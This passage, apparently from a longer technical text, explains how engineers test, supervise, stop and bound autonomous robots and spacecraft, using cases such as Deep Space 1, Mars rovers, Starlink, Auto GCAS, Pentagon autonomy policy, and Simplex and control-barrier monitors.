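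The simulator may also start from the wrong state. In January 2004, on its 18th Martian day, NASA's Spirit rover, which followed command sequences, stopped communicating after files built up in its flash memory. A simulation that began with a nearly empty memory would have missed this, even if it ran that day's commands exactly. Before the landing, NASA estimated that a coding error that shut a rover down overnight would waste about $4.4 million.

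Testing can also miss faults that depend on timing. Spirit's software had more than a hundred threads, which are programs that run side by side, and one simulation covers only one of the many orders in which their steps can interleave.

### Examining the program itself

Ordinary testing runs a program on selected inputs and checks the results. Other methods can reveal faults that would occur in runs engineers have not tried.

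In model checking, engineers write a simplified model of the program, with few enough possible states for a computer to explore. They then write down a property that should always hold, such as "if a task loses something it depends on, it eventually stops". The model checker starts from the initial state, takes every possible next step, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no new ones. If any path breaks the property, the tool prints the steps that led there. Otherwise, the property holds for the model, but it may still fail in the real program if the simplification removed the faulty detail.

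In static analysis, a tool reads the code without running it. One common technique, abstract interpretation, tracks the range of values each variable could have. If x could be anything from 0 to 10 and a line divides by x − 5, the tool flags a possible division by zero. The ranges are approximate, so the tool also flags many lines that are safe.

In runtime analysis, engineers run the program and record events such as when each thread reserves a resource. A tool then looks for signs that the same events could have caused a failure if they had happened in a different order. Suppose again that an arm program and a picture program both need the camera and some memory, but reserve them in opposite orders. If one finishes before the other starts, the test passes, but the tool will still report a possible deadlock.

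### The Remote Agent's executive

The Remote Agent's executive carried out plans by starting and monitoring tasks. In April and May 1997, Havelund and colleagues applied the model checker SPIN to some of its core functions. Reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model took them 12 person-weeks. Checking the model took about another week, and each search lasted at most 20 seconds.

Tasks in the executive lock the conditions they need. For example, a task that takes pictures locks the camera's "on" setting so that no other task can turn it off. Havelund and colleagues checked whether every task releases its locks before it ends, and whether a task always stops if the spacecraft loses a condition the task has locked. They found five errors. In their summary, they describe all five as concurrency errors (faults in how programs run side by side), but the fifth was a harmless inefficiency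 that ran some code twice.

Freed and colleagues later wrote that these errors had escaped extensive testing, which slightly overstates the case. The analysis took place early in development, before most of the testing, and the developers judged that tests would probably not have found the errors.

The flight supports their judgement. One of the errors was in a background program that checks for new events and goes to sleep if there are none. If an event arrived between the check and the sleep, the program missed it. The remedy is to prevent other programs from running between the two steps. Programmers made the same mistake in code they wrote after the 1997 analysis, and over 300 hours of system tests did not reveal it. On 18 May 1999, about 20 hours after the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, the mistake left two threads waiting for each other, and the executive stopped.

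The 3/p rule makes this less surprising. Running for 300 hours without a failure supports only the claim that failures occur less than once per 100 hours. At one failure per 100 hours, the chance of a failure within 20 hours would be 18%. The fault may also have been more likely on the spacecraft's computer than on the ground, because the order in which threads run depends on the machine and its other workload.

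After the failure, Havelund and colleagues spent a weekend trying to find the fault without help from the engineers who had already located it. Some of them read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. The others, who didn't know what their colleagues suspected, built a model of those lines, and by Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock. But several people had recognised the pattern from 1997. The exercise is therefore better evidence that model checking can confirm a suspicion quickly, and weaker evidence that it can find an unfamiliar fault in a large program.

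### The comparison on the K9 rover

*Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, by Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, describes a controlled experiment in which NASA's Ames Research Center later compared these methods with ordinary testing. The software was the executive of K9, an experimental rover. The researchers put bugs that its developers had already fixed back into the code. Four two-person teams then looked for them, each using a different method. The teams had three days of training and then 16 hours for each of three versions of the program, and they reported every hour on what they were doing.

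The researchers selected 12 bugs but could use only ten because one served as a training example and the program could never reach another. The teams that used model checking and runtime analysis found more of the concurrency bugs than the testers did. One remaining bug was a data race, in which threads use the same variable at the same time without protection. Runtime analysis found it in every version, but the testers never did. Only the model checkers found the most complex deadlock, a kind that the runtime tool could not detect.

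The testers also missed two bugs that appeared only when the rover received a badly formed plan. They had deliberately written such plans but had not worked through the combinations systematically. The runtime analysis team did best on bugs in how plans were carried out, but it found many of them as the testers did, by comparing printed output with what should have happened. Its tool for checking formal rules took so long to set up for each plan that the team often didn't use it.

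Brat and colleagues could not compare static analysis directly with the other methods, because the team using it worked on a version of the program in a different programming language and looked for different kinds of errors. The tool usually took about eight hours to run and flagged so many lines that the team overlooked some obvious errors and reported many false ones. While sorting through the flagged lines, two people read the code so carefully that they also found four real errors the tool could not have detected.

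The results favour the newer methods, but Brat and colleagues say that their findings don't generalise. The experiment had only two people per method, too few to separate the effect of a method from the skill of its users, especially as the researchers gave each person the method he or she knew best. One member of the model checking team had helped to develop the tool that the team used.

The researchers left 18 previously unknown bugs that the teams reported out of the comparison because they couldn't work out what had caused each one. Some may have been the same fault in different forms. The testers and the runtime analysis team found most of these bugs, and model checking found only two, so testing might have looked better if the researchers had been able to count them.

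### Proof, simulation and experience

Engineers don't need trials to establish a property they can prove, because a proof covers every input. But large programs are usually too complicated to prove. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal proof of life-critical systems is practical only if engineers design the systems to suit it. Butler, Caldwell and Di Vito (1991) go further in *Design Strategy for a Formally Verified Reliable Computing Platform*, recommending techniques that engineers can describe completely in mathematics over more powerful or flexible ones that they can only simulate and test. Managers make much the same choice when they choose a scripted robot over a more intelligent one.

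An intelligent robot may still contain a part small enough to prove correct. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) proposes separating the component that makes logical decisions from the continuous control of movement. Engineers can model check the decisions, analyse the movement by other means, and combine the results. They might prove, for example, that a rover never decides to drive while it believes its arm is extended, but they would need other evidence that its beliefs about the arm's position are correct.

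Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, is optimistic about formal methods but found that space missions had made limited use of them. Apart from a few cases, such as model checking of critical code for the Curiosity rover, the missions he surveyed relied on testing, expert reviews and static analysis tools. One reason he gives is that writing a formal description of correct behaviour takes a lot of work, and the description may itself contain mistakes. Others are that space missions combine geometry, time, power and other resources in ways that are hard to express formally, that there can be too many cases for a computer to check, and that few people have the necessary expertise.

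Clear requirements are even harder to write for learned policies, since nobody has a formal definition of what a rock looks like in a camera image. *Assured Autonomy* likewise identifies the lack of clear requirements as a major obstacle to verification. When the InnoCube and Astrobee teams flew learned policies in 2025, they relied on simulation beforehand and on separate software that could switch the policy off. Such software is much easier to check than a neural network.

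Large-scale simulation deals with the shortage of testing time. Thirty copies of a simulator, each running 100 times faster than real time, would get through 2,995 mission days in a day. But the calculation would then apply only to the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out a sticking wheel, more runs will make the result more precise without correcting for the omission. Simulation is more convincing for finding failures than for proving that they are rare, and it finds more when engineers choose the cases systematically. After the K9 experiment, Brat and colleagues built a system that generates every possible plan structure up to a certain size and automatically checks that the rover's software carries each one out correctly. The testers had missed badly formed plans, which this system would have generated only if its definition of a plan included them.

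Real use doesn't depend on a simulator, and Freed and colleagues consider a long history of varied use perhaps the best single source of trust in complex software. NASA's Autonomous Sciencecraft software, which analysed images aboard the Earth Observing One satellite and changed the satellite's plans in response, has one of the longest records. Chien reports that NASA planned a six-month experiment, but the software did so well that it ran the satellite's operations for over a dozen years, until 2017.

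The Autonomous Sciencecraft's software almost certainly contained bugs throughout. Chien cites a rate of 0.1 remaining defects per 1,000 lines for the Space Shuttle's exceptionally well-tested software and 1.4 in a broader survey. At those rates, the Sciencecraft's 100,000 or so lines would contain between 10 and 140 defects. Things did go wrong in operation, mostly because of how parts of the system fitted together rather than simple coding errors.

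The team had studied more than 80 ways that incorrect operation could harm the satellite, and had the planner, the executive and the basic flight software each enforce the safety rules separately. The long record is therefore evidence for the three layers together, and a mission that reused the planner without the other two could not rely on it.

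## Stopping, correcting and overriding a robot

Testing can't remove every fault, so the people who run a robot also need a way to step in when it goes wrong. They have to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and send a command. The robot then has to obey, and obeying has to bring it to a safe state. All of this must fit into the time before harm is done:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(send) + t(obey) + t(reach safety) < t(harm)

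A big red button shortens only the sending, and it does nothing for an operator who hasn't noticed the problem.

### Where an intervention can fail

People may not notice a fault if a planner keeps scheduling around it. Diagnosing the fault can take longer than the event itself, and sometimes nobody finds the cause. The Astrobee team never explained its robot's missed docking, but holding still was safe whatever the cause. People can often stop a robot without knowing what went wrong, but they usually need to know before they can correct it.

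Even after operators diagnose a fault, they may hold back a correction because a hasty one can do more damage than the original fault. The Deep Space 1 team held back its patch for the Remote Agent for this reason. Operators also need an open communication link to send a command. On InnoCube, when a fault appeared just after one of the short radio passes, they had to wait for the next pass to respond.

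A robot may fail to respond to a command, particularly if the fault affects the computer that handles commands. After the Mars rover Spirit's flash memory filled up, the rover kept restarting and stayed on through the Martian night, draining its batteries while engineers tried to shut it down. Even a robot that responds at once needs time to become safe. A car at 110 kilometres an hour travels about 60 metres after the brakes engage.

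### The delay to Mars

On its record drive, NASA's Perseverance rover averaged about 1.56 metres a minute. Suppose it is moving at that speed, with Mars 20 light-minutes away, when it sends a picture that shows a wheel starting to sink. The picture takes 20 minutes to reach Earth. If an engineer replies instantly, the correction takes another 20 minutes to reach the rover, which has meanwhile driven

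1.56 × (20 + 20) ≈ 62 metres

*NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* (Buntz, 2026) gives a one-way signal time of roughly 4 to 24 minutes, depending on where the planets are. Even if operators replied instantly to a picture from the moving rover, it would travel 12 to 75 metres between sending the picture and receiving the reply. Ten minutes spent studying the picture would add another 16 metres. Rover drivers usually mark a route with points no more than 100 metres apart, so with a one-way delay of 20 minutes the rover could cover more than half the distance between two points before anyone could turn it.

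In practice, the wait is much longer than 40 minutes. A rover sends most of its data through spacecraft orbiting Mars that each pass overhead for only a few minutes at a time. The team on Earth then needs hours to study the data and write and check new commands, which it normally sends once per sol, or Martian day. A picture taken at noon might leave Mars in the late afternoon, and the response might arrive the next morning. Touma, Daş and colleagues (2025) describe this schedule for Perseverance in *AI Space Cortex*. The rover's software drives and schedules on its own for a limited period before the team responds on the next sol.

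By then the drive has been over for hours. Only the length of the drive the team approved and the rover's own software therefore limit how far it can travel in error. Spirit became stuck in soft soil in 2009, and although the team could keep sending corrections, it never got the rover out.

Some people conclude from the delay that distant robots need autonomy, because nobody can steer them from Earth, while others conclude that autonomy is too risky there, because nobody on Earth can supervise it.

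Both are right about supervision from moment to moment, but the second conclusion is weaker than it seems, because nobody can supervise a command sequence that way either. If the soil is softer than the team believed, a scripted rover will drive into it just as surely, and a correction will arrive just as late. The script's advantage is that it is predictable, which doesn't depend on the radio link. The first conclusion also needs a qualification. A rover that stops at every doubtful rock usually loses only time, and a robot that can safely wait may not need much autonomy.

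Missions can also divide decisions between people and the robot by how soon they are needed. Touma and colleagues describe how OSIRIS-REx, the NASA spacecraft that brought back a sample from the asteroid Bennu, used two independent systems to guide itself through the final approach, aiming to touch down within 25 metres of a chosen point. People on Earth had months to choose that point, and they checked afterwards that the spacecraft had collected its sample, but there was no time to consult them about an error in the last minutes of the approach.

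### Safe mode

Most spacecraft also have a simple way to interrupt their own operation. Small onboard programs check for signs of trouble, such as a falling battery voltage or a loss of orientation. If they find one, they cancel the current command sequence and put the spacecraft into safe mode. The spacecraft then switches off everything it can do without, usually turns its solar panels towards the Sun, and keeps a radio link open to Earth. Engineers work out what happened and restart the equipment in stages.

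Safe mode changes the order of an intervention. The spacecraft first enters a safe state, and people then take as much time as they need to understand the situation and decide what to do. This works well if a safe state exists and delay does little harm.

On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons spacecraft was due to fly past Pluto, its main computer became overloaded and it entered safe mode. Signals took about four and a half hours each way, and the team needed three days to get back to the planned observations. A similar pause on the day of the flyby would have defeated most of the mission's purpose, since the spacecraft couldn't slow down or turn back. The team had therefore set up the software to respond to a fault around the closest approach by trying to fix it and resume the planned sequence, without waiting for instructions from Earth.

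During a landing, a spacecraft has no safe state to enter because it can't pause partway down. On Mars, the descent from the top of the atmosphere to the ground takes about seven minutes. When a signal takes longer than that to reach Earth, the spacecraft has already landed or crashed by the time anyone on Earth learns that the descent has begun.

An underwater robot in trouble can usually drop a weight and float to the surface, then radio its position and wait for a ship. Under an ice shelf, the same response would leave it pressed against the ice, out of radio contact and perhaps many kilometres from open water. The best chance of recovering it may be for it to keep going until it is out from under the ice, even with a damaged sensor.

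A lander on Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter, could stop without crashing or getting lost, but stopping would use up its limited operating time. Touma and colleagues explain that it would run on a finite battery in intense radiation. It might also have no relay orbiter, which would limit it to communicating with Earth for about 40 hours of each 85-hour orbit. If it entered safe mode just as contact ended, it could wait 45 hours before anyone could begin to help, which is more than 9% of the mission for a lander with a 20-day battery.

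They instead propose software that diagnoses faults and recovers from them without help. One part compares the hardware's behaviour with a model to find the source of a fault. The software can then retry the action, restart a component or, if a joint in the robotic arm is damaged, remeasure the arm's movement and recalibrate it. A separate display shows operators what the software detected and why it acted. The team tested this at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory by deliberately introducing faults into a lander prototype.

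Such tests can show that the software handles the faults its designers thought of. A wrong diagnosis is more dangerous than it would be in safe mode, because the software acts on it. It might recalibrate a healthy arm because a camera has shifted, and then dig in the wrong place. This is a good reason to prefer safe mode when a spacecraft can wait, but a fairly reliable recovery could be safer if waiting would take up a tenth of the spacecraft's life.

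### Emergency stops on humanoid robots

Cutting the power is the obvious way to stop a robot on the ground, but it can make a humanoid fall. An industrial arm generally has brakes that lock its joints when the power fails, so it stops and stays in place. A humanoid needs its motors to keep correcting its balance. Without power, its knees fold, or, if brakes lock them, it goes rigid and will topple if it was in the middle of a step.

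A simple model shows how little time there is. Treat the robot as a weight at height h on a stiff pole that pivots at the ankles. Once nothing corrects the balance, a small initial lean θ₀ grows as

θ(t) ≈ θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With the weight 0.9 metres up, a lean of one degree grows to 30 degrees in about 1.2 seconds. A 70-kilogram robot that falls from that height releases about 620 joules, roughly as much as a 6-kilogram dumbbell dropped from ten metres. A bystander who presses the button because the robot is too close may bring it down on himself.

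Falls also damage the robot. The Chinese company Unitree's new H2-X humanoid lost part of a leg after a failed side flip at an event in Hangzhou in October 2026, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Nobody had cut its power, but a robot that loses power while standing can hit the floor just as hard.

Engineers already distinguish between stopping a machine by cutting its power immediately and bringing it to a controlled halt before cutting the power. A humanoid could make a controlled stop by crouching or sitting down first. But crouching requires working motors, sensors and software, and people are most likely to press the stop button when one of these has failed. A humanoid therefore needs both kinds of stop and a rule for choosing between them.

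An incident at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing shows the opposite problem, a robot that staff seemingly couldn't switch off quickly. Video shows a humanoid on its back, flailing its arms and legs, while several people try to restrain it. RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу* (2026) credits the footage to Cnwest, a Chinese news portal. According to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026), the robot fell after its remote-control link "reportedly" failed, and its operators seemed to struggle to turn it off. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) adds that available reports point to a technical malfunction and not to the robot acting independently.

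None of these reports names the manufacturer or cites an investigation, and they all rely on similar circulating footage, so they do little to confirm each other. The video shows the flailing and the slow shutdown, but the cause is still unknown. Losing a remote link wouldn't by itself explain the fall, because a humanoid normally balances using its onboard computer.

A columnist in Mint (2026) writes that staff had to pin the robot down to switch it off, and argues that home robots need a physical switch that cuts power to the motors without relying on Wi-Fi or the robot's software. Such a switch would have been suitable in Beijing, because the robot was already lying on its back and couldn't fall. But cutting the power to a robot on a staircase could make it fall onto a child below.

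### Taking over from a machine that usually works

An operator can also take control of the robot instead of stopping it. To do this well, the operator needs situational awareness, which means knowing what the robot and its surroundings are doing and what is likely to happen next. People lose this awareness when they only watch. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle rare emergencies with less practice and less recent knowledge of the system.

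The best-known measurements come from cars. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers nearly 800 metres in 26 seconds. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers who had taken back control after a period of automated driving needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

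These figures describe people doing a familiar task with the road in front of them, so they don't transfer directly to robots. An operator taking back control of a spacecraft from an automated planner must also work out what the planner chose, which could easily take hours. But many robots can hold still during a handover, unlike a car on a motorway.

A supervisor can be present without having any real control, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, showed in March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel when it struck Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software repeatedly misclassified her. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up only about a second before the crash. Even an attentive operator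 would have had to notice that the car wasn't braking, and a supervisor who has watched a car brake correctly hundreds of times tends to wait for it to do so again.

People who might depend on such systems still want to be able to override them. Anderson (2026), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, surveyed 25 people, most of whom had been astronauts or had taken part in simulated missions on Earth. None favoured fully autonomous decisions, and the group considered an always-available human override essential. A crew on the way to Mars could use one without waiting for a radio signal. But the survey measured what the volunteers would accept, and can't show whether a tired crew member would understand a failing life-support system quickly enough to override its software correctly.

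### Starlink satellites and their neighbours

Sometimes the people who most need to predict a robot's behavior have no control over it. SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which provide internet access from low orbit, avoid collisions automatically. Each satellite receives tracking data on objects that may come close. If the estimated chance of a collision exceeds a set threshold, the satellite plans and makes a small change of orbit without needing approval from anyone on the ground.

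It would be hard to run thousands of satellites otherwise. SpaceX told the US Federal Communications Commission that its satellites made 144,404 avoidance manoeuvres between December 2024 and May 2025, or almost 800 a day. *New Scientist* put the total for 2025 at about 300,000.

Most of those Starlink manoeuvres were meant to avoid collisions that almost certainly wouldn't have happened. SpaceX acts when the chance of a collision exceeds about 3 in 10 million, whereas many operators wait until it reaches 1 in 10,000. If all 144,404 encounters had been exactly at SpaceX's threshold, doing nothing would have led to an expected 0.04 collisions. The true figure is higher because many encounters were riskier than that.

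The low threshold makes each Starlink satellite safer, but it also makes the satellites move more often, so their positions are harder for everyone else to predict. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice moved out of the way of Starlink satellites that year. It said that one of them had been manoeuvring continuously, by a strategy that China didn't know, so its path was hard to estimate. The United States replied that its tracking had shown no significant risk of collision. Both accounts could be true, because a crew that doesn't know where a satellite will be may reasonably move away even if the satellite was never going to hit the station.

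Two careful operators can also raise the risk of a collision by dodging towards each other, as two delivery robots might in a corridor. To prevent this, NASA and SpaceX agreed in March 2021 that Starlink satellites would move out of the way of NASA's spacecraft, which would hold their course so that the satellites' automatic avoidance system could plan around it.

A more general remedy is for operators to share planned trajectories, including intended manoeuvres. SpaceX publishes predicted paths for its satellites, so another operator can check its own plans against them without understanding or controlling the software that chose them. A prediction is no longer valid once the satellite's plan changes, so operators have to keep updating it and others have to keep reading it. Operators can also miss messages. In September 2019, before SpaceX's avoidance system took over this work, the European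 Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite away from a Starlink satellite after the collision risk rose. SpaceX explained that a fault in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing the later warnings.

Operators also have to share trajectories in both directions. In December 2025 SpaceX said that a satellite from a recent Chinese launch had passed about 200 metres from one of its own, and that nobody had sent it the new satellite's trajectory. Starlink's software can't avoid an object if its prediction of the object's position is wrong.

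### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

Stopping a robot too late is hardest to put right when the robot is a weapon. The US Department of Defense sets its rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. The directive defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes a requirement that weapons be designed to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to switch a weapon on, and no one has to approve each shot.

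On predictability, the directive calls for realistic testing to show that a weapon works as its users expect, even against an enemy who is trying to confuse it. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or seek an operator's input before continuing. These rules mostly set limits on the weapon's behaviour, so they allow a weapon whose individual choices nobody can foresee. On controllability, the directive calls for controls that trained operators readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

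Those procedures help only while an operator can still reach the weapon. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that the degree of human control over a weapon depends on its design, how people use it, and whether an operator can intervene before an attack, although people often classify weapons by whether a human is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. It gives the example of a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July 2026. According to a *New York Times* investigation described in the article, people directed the drone to the petrol station and its software then picked the specific target, probably propane tanks.

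American military practice may be moving from human approval towards human supervision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg investigation, reports that targeting guidance from April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. The two statements don't strictly contradict, because the guidance describes possible future systems and the official described current ones. But a person who only monitors has to notice a bad decision and stop it in time, and can no longer prevent it simply by not initiating the action.

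A procedure for switching off a system is of little use if nobody is watching for the behaviour that would call for it. For an October 2026 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all of them were weapons.

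On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026), ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. It also requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". No news of a reissued directive seems to have come out by early December, when Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) described plans for a new command devoted to autonomous weapons, so the 2023 text was probably still in force then.

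## Limits built around an intelligent controller

People often notice a fault too late to stop a robot, so engineers also build in limits that take effect automatically. Because nobody can predict every choice an intelligent controller will make, they try to show that the robot will stay within safe limits whatever the controller chooses. A run-time monitor is a program that enforces these limits while the robot works. Engineers keep it simple so that they can check it far more thoroughly than the controller.

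### The Simplex design

The best-known arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. *S3A* (2012) describes its principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and mentions uses in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft.

A Simplex system has a complex controller that does the job well but that nobody has proved safe, such as a neural network, a planner or even a human pilot. It also has a trusted controller, which may do little more than brake or hold still, but which engineers can verify. A monitor decides many times a second which of them commands the robot. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the routine as an algorithm:

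1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the robot would be, and how fast it would be moving, one step after obeying that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the robot safe from there.
4. If it could, the robot obeys the proposed command. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over.

The check has to look ahead because a robot that has broken no rule may already be unable to avoid breaking one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor must therefore switch to the trusted controller early enough for that controller to prevent a violation.

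If the robot starts in a state from which the trusted controller can keep it safe, this routine keeps it in such states, because every command has either passed the check or come from the trusted controller. This argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so a team can retrain or replace that controller's neural network without proving safety again. If the team relied on a count of successful trials instead, it would have to restart the count after each change. The argument does assume that the sensors are right and that the monitor's model matches the real robot.

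Engineers can calculate the recoverable states beforehand, which is hard for a machine with many moving parts. They can instead have the monitor simulate the trusted controller's manoeuvre as the robot moves, which takes computing power and an accurate forecast. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge of the design. Engineers also have to design this logic separately for each use, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out.

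Systems that switch from a complex controller to a trusted one when there is danger also need a rule for switching back. If the complex controller regains control as soon as the danger passes, the robot may switch rapidly between the two and wear out its motors. Some designs therefore keep the trusted controller in control for a set time, or until a person resets the system.

### A recovery system for fighter aircraft

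In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled the nose up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues use Auto GCAS as their main example of the Simplex design. The unverified controller is the pilot, and the trusted controller can perform only one manoeuvre, levelling the wings and pulling up at five times the force of gravity. The monitor continually predicts that manoeuvre's path and compares it with a terrain map. If the path, plus a buffer, would meet the ground, the system takes over.

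The system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot had told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Using these results, the designers treated a recovery as acceptable if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

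### The aviation standard

Aviation authorities traditionally gain confidence in software from the way its developers specify, write and check it before flight. A neural network fits this process badly. ASTM International, a standards body, offered drone makers another route in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), which gives guidance on showing an authority that a monitor keeps a drone's flight acceptably safe. The current version of the standard, F3269, is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It applies to aircraft systems more generally and covers functions not built to traditional aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf ones.

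The standard moves the burden of proof from the complex function to the parts around it, which must meet whatever level of assurance a safety assessment calls for. A company could therefore let a neural network choose a drone's route, but would have to show that the monitor and the backup meet the required level. The aviation authority still decides whether the evidence is good enough. Engineers from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration helped to write Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), *ASTM F3269*, which explains the reasons for the revision, so the idea has support outside universities.

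### Control barriers and the distance to a wall

A Simplex monitor replaces the complex controller's command altogether. A control barrier lets engineers change the command only as much as safety requires.

Let x be the robot's state, such as its position and speed, and let u be the command. For many robots the state changes as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where f(x) is the change that would happen without a command and g(x) is the effect of each unit of command. Engineers then choose a function h(x) that measures the safety margin, so that the robot is safe while h(x) is zero or more. The control-barrier condition is

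∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here ∇h(x), the gradient of h, gives the change in the margin for a small change in each part of the state, so the first term is the rate at which the margin changes under the command u. The function α is zero when the margin is zero and rises with it. The margin may therefore shrink quickly while it is large, only slowly when it is small, and not at all once it reaches zero. A filter takes the controller's command and finds the closest one that meets the condition.

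Suppose a robot is heading straight for a wall at speed v. It can brake at a rate a, but takes a time τ to react. It covers vτ before the brakes engage and v²/(2a) while stopping, so its distance d from the wall must satisfy

d ≥ v²/(2a) + vτ

At 1 metre a second, with braking of 2 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the robot needs 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 metres to stop. At 2 metres a second it needs 1.4 metres, about three times as much. Both figures assume that the robot doesn't speed up during the reaction time.

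The margin is the distance left over, h = d − v²/(2a) − vτ. If u is the robot's acceleration and α(h) = γh, where γ is a constant that the engineers choose, the condition becomes

u ≤ (γh − v) / (v/a + τ)

With γ at 1 per second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second may hold its speed 1.45 metres from the wall but may not accelerate. If it is still moving that fast at 0.95 metres, it must brake at 0.71 metres per second squared, and at 0.45 metres it must brake at 1.43. Its brakes can deliver 2. A simple Simplex monitor would let it continue at full speed to 0.45 metres and then brake as hard as possible. Engineers who find the filter too restrictive can raise γ. At 5 per second, the robot may hold its speed until it is 0.65 metres away.

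### Distances between robots and people

Unlike a wall, a person can walk towards the robot while it is stopping. The International Organization for Standardization's specification for industrial robots that work near people, ISO/TS 15066 (2016), therefore adds the distance the person could cover:

S = w(τ + v/a) + vτ + v²/(2a) + C

S is the separation the robot must keep, and w is the person's walking speed, which engineers take as 1.6 metres a second unless they measure it. v/a is the time the robot takes to stop once it starts braking. C is the allowance for errors in measuring positions and for how far someone can reach past a sensor before it responds.

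Even with C at zero, the robot from the wall example would need 1.6 × 0.7 + 0.45 = 1.57 metres between itself and a worker. If the worker is 1.2 metres away, the robot must slow down to about 0.74 metres a second, and if the worker is half a metre away, to about 0.17. Within 32 centimetres it can't move at all. A more intelligent planner wouldn't change these limits, but it might arrange the work so the robot reaches them less often.

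### Cruder limits

Many robots work inside limits that need much less mathematics. A geofence is a boundary on a map that a drone or vehicle may not cross. It still needs a stopping margin. A drone flying at 15 metres per second travels another 52.5 metres if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared after a one-second delay. Geofences can conflict with other limits. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that handles the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might cross a geofence to avoid hitting the ground.

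Caps on speed and force limit the harm a robot does if everything else fails. Industrial arms usually move at no more than 0.25 metres a second when a person guides them from close by. In the wall example, a robot at that speed needs less than 7 centimetres to stop. Where contact with people is likely, manufacturers can limit how hard an arm pushes, though an arm holding a knife can injure someone even at low force.

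An approved list specifies which actions the robot may take. A rover might be allowed to drive and take pictures on its own but not to drill. Because the list restricts actions individually, it can allow harmful combinations, such as running an arm and a radio that together draw too much power. A time limit restricts how long a fault can continue before a person checks the robot.

People can also check each plan before the robot carries it out, as NASA's engineers did by simulating AI-written routes for the Perseverance rover. The team does not have to predict what the planner will produce, because it can examine the actual plan, much as it would a command sequence. This works only if the robot can wait for approval and the reviewers understand the plan well enough to reject a bad one.

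### Learned controllers flown inside limits

The InnoCube and Astrobee teams both flew their neural networks inside limits of this kind. Before InnoCube's first test, Djebko and colleagues worked through the ways a faulty controller could harm the satellite. Their main worry was a fast spin, which could disrupt communications and reduce solar power as well as strain the antennas. They built what they call a Safety Cage around the network, and its limits became looser as the tests went on:

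| Limit | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the three reaction wheels | 1,000, 1,000 and 500 rpm | 1,500, 1,500 and 700 rpm |
| Change in wheel speed | 50 rpm each second | 100 rpm each second |

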